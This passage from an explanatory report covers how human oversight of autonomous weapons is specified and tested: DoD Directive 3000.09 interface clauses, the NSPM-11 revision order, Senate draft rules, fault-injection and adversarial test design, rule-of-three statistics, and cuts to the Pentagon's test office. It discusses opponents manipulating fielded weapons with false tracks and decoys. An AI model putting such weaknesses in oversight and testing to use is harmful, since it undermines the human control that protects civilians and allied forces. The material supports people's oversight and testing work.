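| MIL-STD-1472: warning lights flash three to five times a second | Yes, with an instrument |
| 3000.09: clear procedures to activate and deactivate | Nearly; it needs a time limit and an error limit |
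| 3000.09: feedback on status | Only once somebody lists the states that operators must be able to tell apart |
| 25.1302: crews can manage expected errors | Only once somebody lists the errors |
| 3000.09: readily understandable to trained operators | Only with set tasks, a training course and a pass mark |
| JSP 936: people understand the system well enough | An aim, until a project defines "enough" |
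| 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | An aim |

The requirements that are easiest to test tend to be the least informative. For example, a lamp can flash at the required rate even if no operator knows what it means. The vaguer requirements cover what matters, and a programme can make most of them testable. "Feedback on status" might become "Within five seconds of a mode change they did not command, at least 95% of trained operators can state the new mode and what the vehicle will do next, while supervising four drones over a link with a 1.5-second delay." If a design failed this test, its manufacturer would have a specific problem to fix.

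"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to turn into a test because the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Commanders have to decide the level, and engineers can then test whether the operator has the time and evidence to exercise that much judgment.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it may have finished one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies even the current directive.

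So there is no new wording to compare with the 2023 interface clauses. When a revision appears, readers should check all three places. It could keep "readily understandable" as policy but drop the duty to verify it before fielding, which would make the interface requirements much weaker while they looked unchanged. A revision could also widen the directive's scope. CSIS wants the directive to treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more of the screens operators work from under the interface clauses.

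The memorandum's purpose is speed. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says it orders a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The argument for this is that opponents change their drones and jammers faster than the Pentagon approves a response, and that soldiers also die waiting for weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force, who said it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat changes quickly.

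A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also argued that an opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, to make the ally restrict American bases or overflights. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He cited no case of an opponent doing this, but false tracks and decoys make it feasible, and a test without an opponent would not reveal the weakness.

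Both sides have a point, and the right speed depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a cheap reconnaissance drone gets lost, its crew can launch another, so units can reasonably learn by using it. A weapon that fires by itself beneath friendly aircraft needs much more evidence before units use it. Cutting interface tests would also save little time, since testing sixty operators for half an hour each takes 30 hours in a simulator.

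The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting such requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also require that:

- operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation
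- fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- the system records the data and logic behind target selection
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Recording target selection is the easiest of these requirements to verify. Designers could do harm if they apply the clause on manual control literally, because a crew that has never flown a drone by hand may be safer commanding it to climb than flying it manually.

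The Senate draft, which would create a drone command, was not yet law in July. It seems not to have passed by 30 November either, because a Pentagon memo of that date, obtained by Vincent, still included plans in case Congress did not legislate for the new command.

### Designing a test that can find the problem

The 737 MAX shows that engineers should inject the cause of a failure, not just its main effect. To test a crew's response to spoofing, they should feed the drone a false satellite position and let everything that depends on it go wrong together, including the map, the route and the fallback. If an instructor just announces that navigation has failed, the crew doesn't have to notice the failure themselves, which is the hardest part of their job.

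Test operators should resemble the people who will use the system. Developers, such as the OFFSET commanders, know the system too well to be representative. A better sample is ordinary crews with only the standard training, including some who barely passed and some at the end of a long watch. If the operator will also be flying a fighter, the test has to include flying.

Tests should include link failures that are harder to handle than a clean break. Testers can add delay, cut only the uplink, freeze the video while the telemetry continues, or restore the link at the worst moment, as happened at Kanoya. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", so a separate team should choose when to interfere and change its methods once the crew have learned them.

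Rare events are harder to test. If a fault occurs once in 100 hours of normal operation, a realistic test would take 6,000 hours to yield 60 observations. Injecting a fault every ten minutes would yield 60 in ten hours, but the crew would be expecting each one. Programmes can inject faults often to measure how well crews diagnose and correct them, then run fewer sessions that are long and mostly uneventful to see whether crews notice faults at all.

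The score also needs to count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who vetoes every engagement will never shoot down a friendly aircraft but will also never stop a missile.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a crew and system get through *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore:

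**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 days |
| More than 1 in 20 | 59 | 3 days |
| More than 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
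| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 4 years |

Ruling out a failure rate higher than one in 20 takes 59 trials without a failure, so about sixty operators would be enough for the 95% requirement above, provided that all of them passed. If one trial fails, ruling out a rate higher than one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

Even an error rate of one in 1,000, which gave the 41 false alarms in the Patriot example, may be too high. To show that fewer than one false alarm should be expected in a month of 41,000 flights, testers would need about 123,000 trials without a false alarm.

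The trials also have to be independent, but trials with people rarely are. A crew that misunderstands a mode will probably misunderstand it every time, so testing more crews provides much more information than running more trials with each crew. Suppose 30 crews each complete 100 trials. If the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.1, statisticians divide the 3,000 trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent trials, which are enough to rule out only failure rates above about one in 92.

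Injecting faults can reduce the number of test flights needed. Suppose a lost link returns at a dangerous moment in one flight in 1,000, and commanders will accept one crash from this cause in 10,000 flights. Showing that the crew meet this limit by testing whole flights would take about 30,000 flights. But the crew only need to handle nine in ten of these dangerous moments, which 29 trials with the fault injected and no failures would show. This reduction depends on the link returning at a dangerous moment in only one flight in 1,000. If an opponent can make that happen on every flight, the same crew might crash on one flight in ten.

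Testing also works best alongside methods that don't depend on the number of trials. For example, a formal check of the modes can cover every sequence in the model, including those that would never come up in 3,000 flights.

### Why road data do not carry over

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That seemed out of reach for test fleets at the time. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, so researchers can now compare the rates of fairly rare crashes directly.

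A military programme can rarely do this. A fleet of 20 drones that each fly ten hours a week accumulates 10,400 hours a year. To rule out a loss rate above one per 100,000 hours, it would have to fly for almost 29 years without losing an aircraft. Actual engagements are even rarer. American Patriot units made only 11 in the 2003 war.

Waymo also collects its miles on the kind of streets where its cars will later drive. Flying a drone for ten thousand hours over a Nevada test range does not show how its crew will cope with jamming over a coast full of fishing boats. An opponent who studies the drone will also seek out conditions that the test range lacked.

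Software is updated in both cars and weapons, and strictly speaking, after each change the old record describes a different machine. A large car fleet can build up a new record in weeks, but a weapons programme cannot, so it has to decide which results still hold. The directive sensibly requires programmes to look for new "operating states" after a software change, and testers may have to test the whole system again if the possible transitions between states have changed. A new silent transition could therefore trigger a new test even if the screen looked the same.

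The largest avoidable difference between civil and military practice is secrecy. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, and NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation errors and near misses since 1976. Military files often stay classified for good reason, since a list of a weapon's failures would help an opponent, but that does not justify withholding the files from other crews of the same weapon, as happened with Patriot's false tracks in 2003. The Senate committee's repository could fix this even if it were closed to the public.

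### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after they enter service.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports his view that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

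The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), takes these figures from the audit:

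| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |

The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. The office also lost its contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and for roughly two months its staff could not access the test data the institute kept.

Oversight is most limited in fast-track acquisition programmes, where autonomy is likely to arrive soonest. Only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, according to the letter. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing for every programme, but without the office, the service that wants the weapon largely checks its own work. The Senate draft would give the office more to do on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds,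 according to the Arms Control Association.

Programs can test faster without testing less. In a separate report of December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the start, test in short cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early testing is better for an interface because engineers can change a screen in a week before the design is fixed, but may need years once crews have trained on it.

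Outsiders now have less information about the Pentagon's weapons testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office missed a deadline to explain to Congress how the cuts had affected its work. According to the lawmakers' letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. The Pentagon's separate plan for responsible AI, which the directive requires autonomous weapons to follow, is also behind schedule. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), summarising another GAO audit, reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. Officials counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether completing them made the systems more trustworthy.
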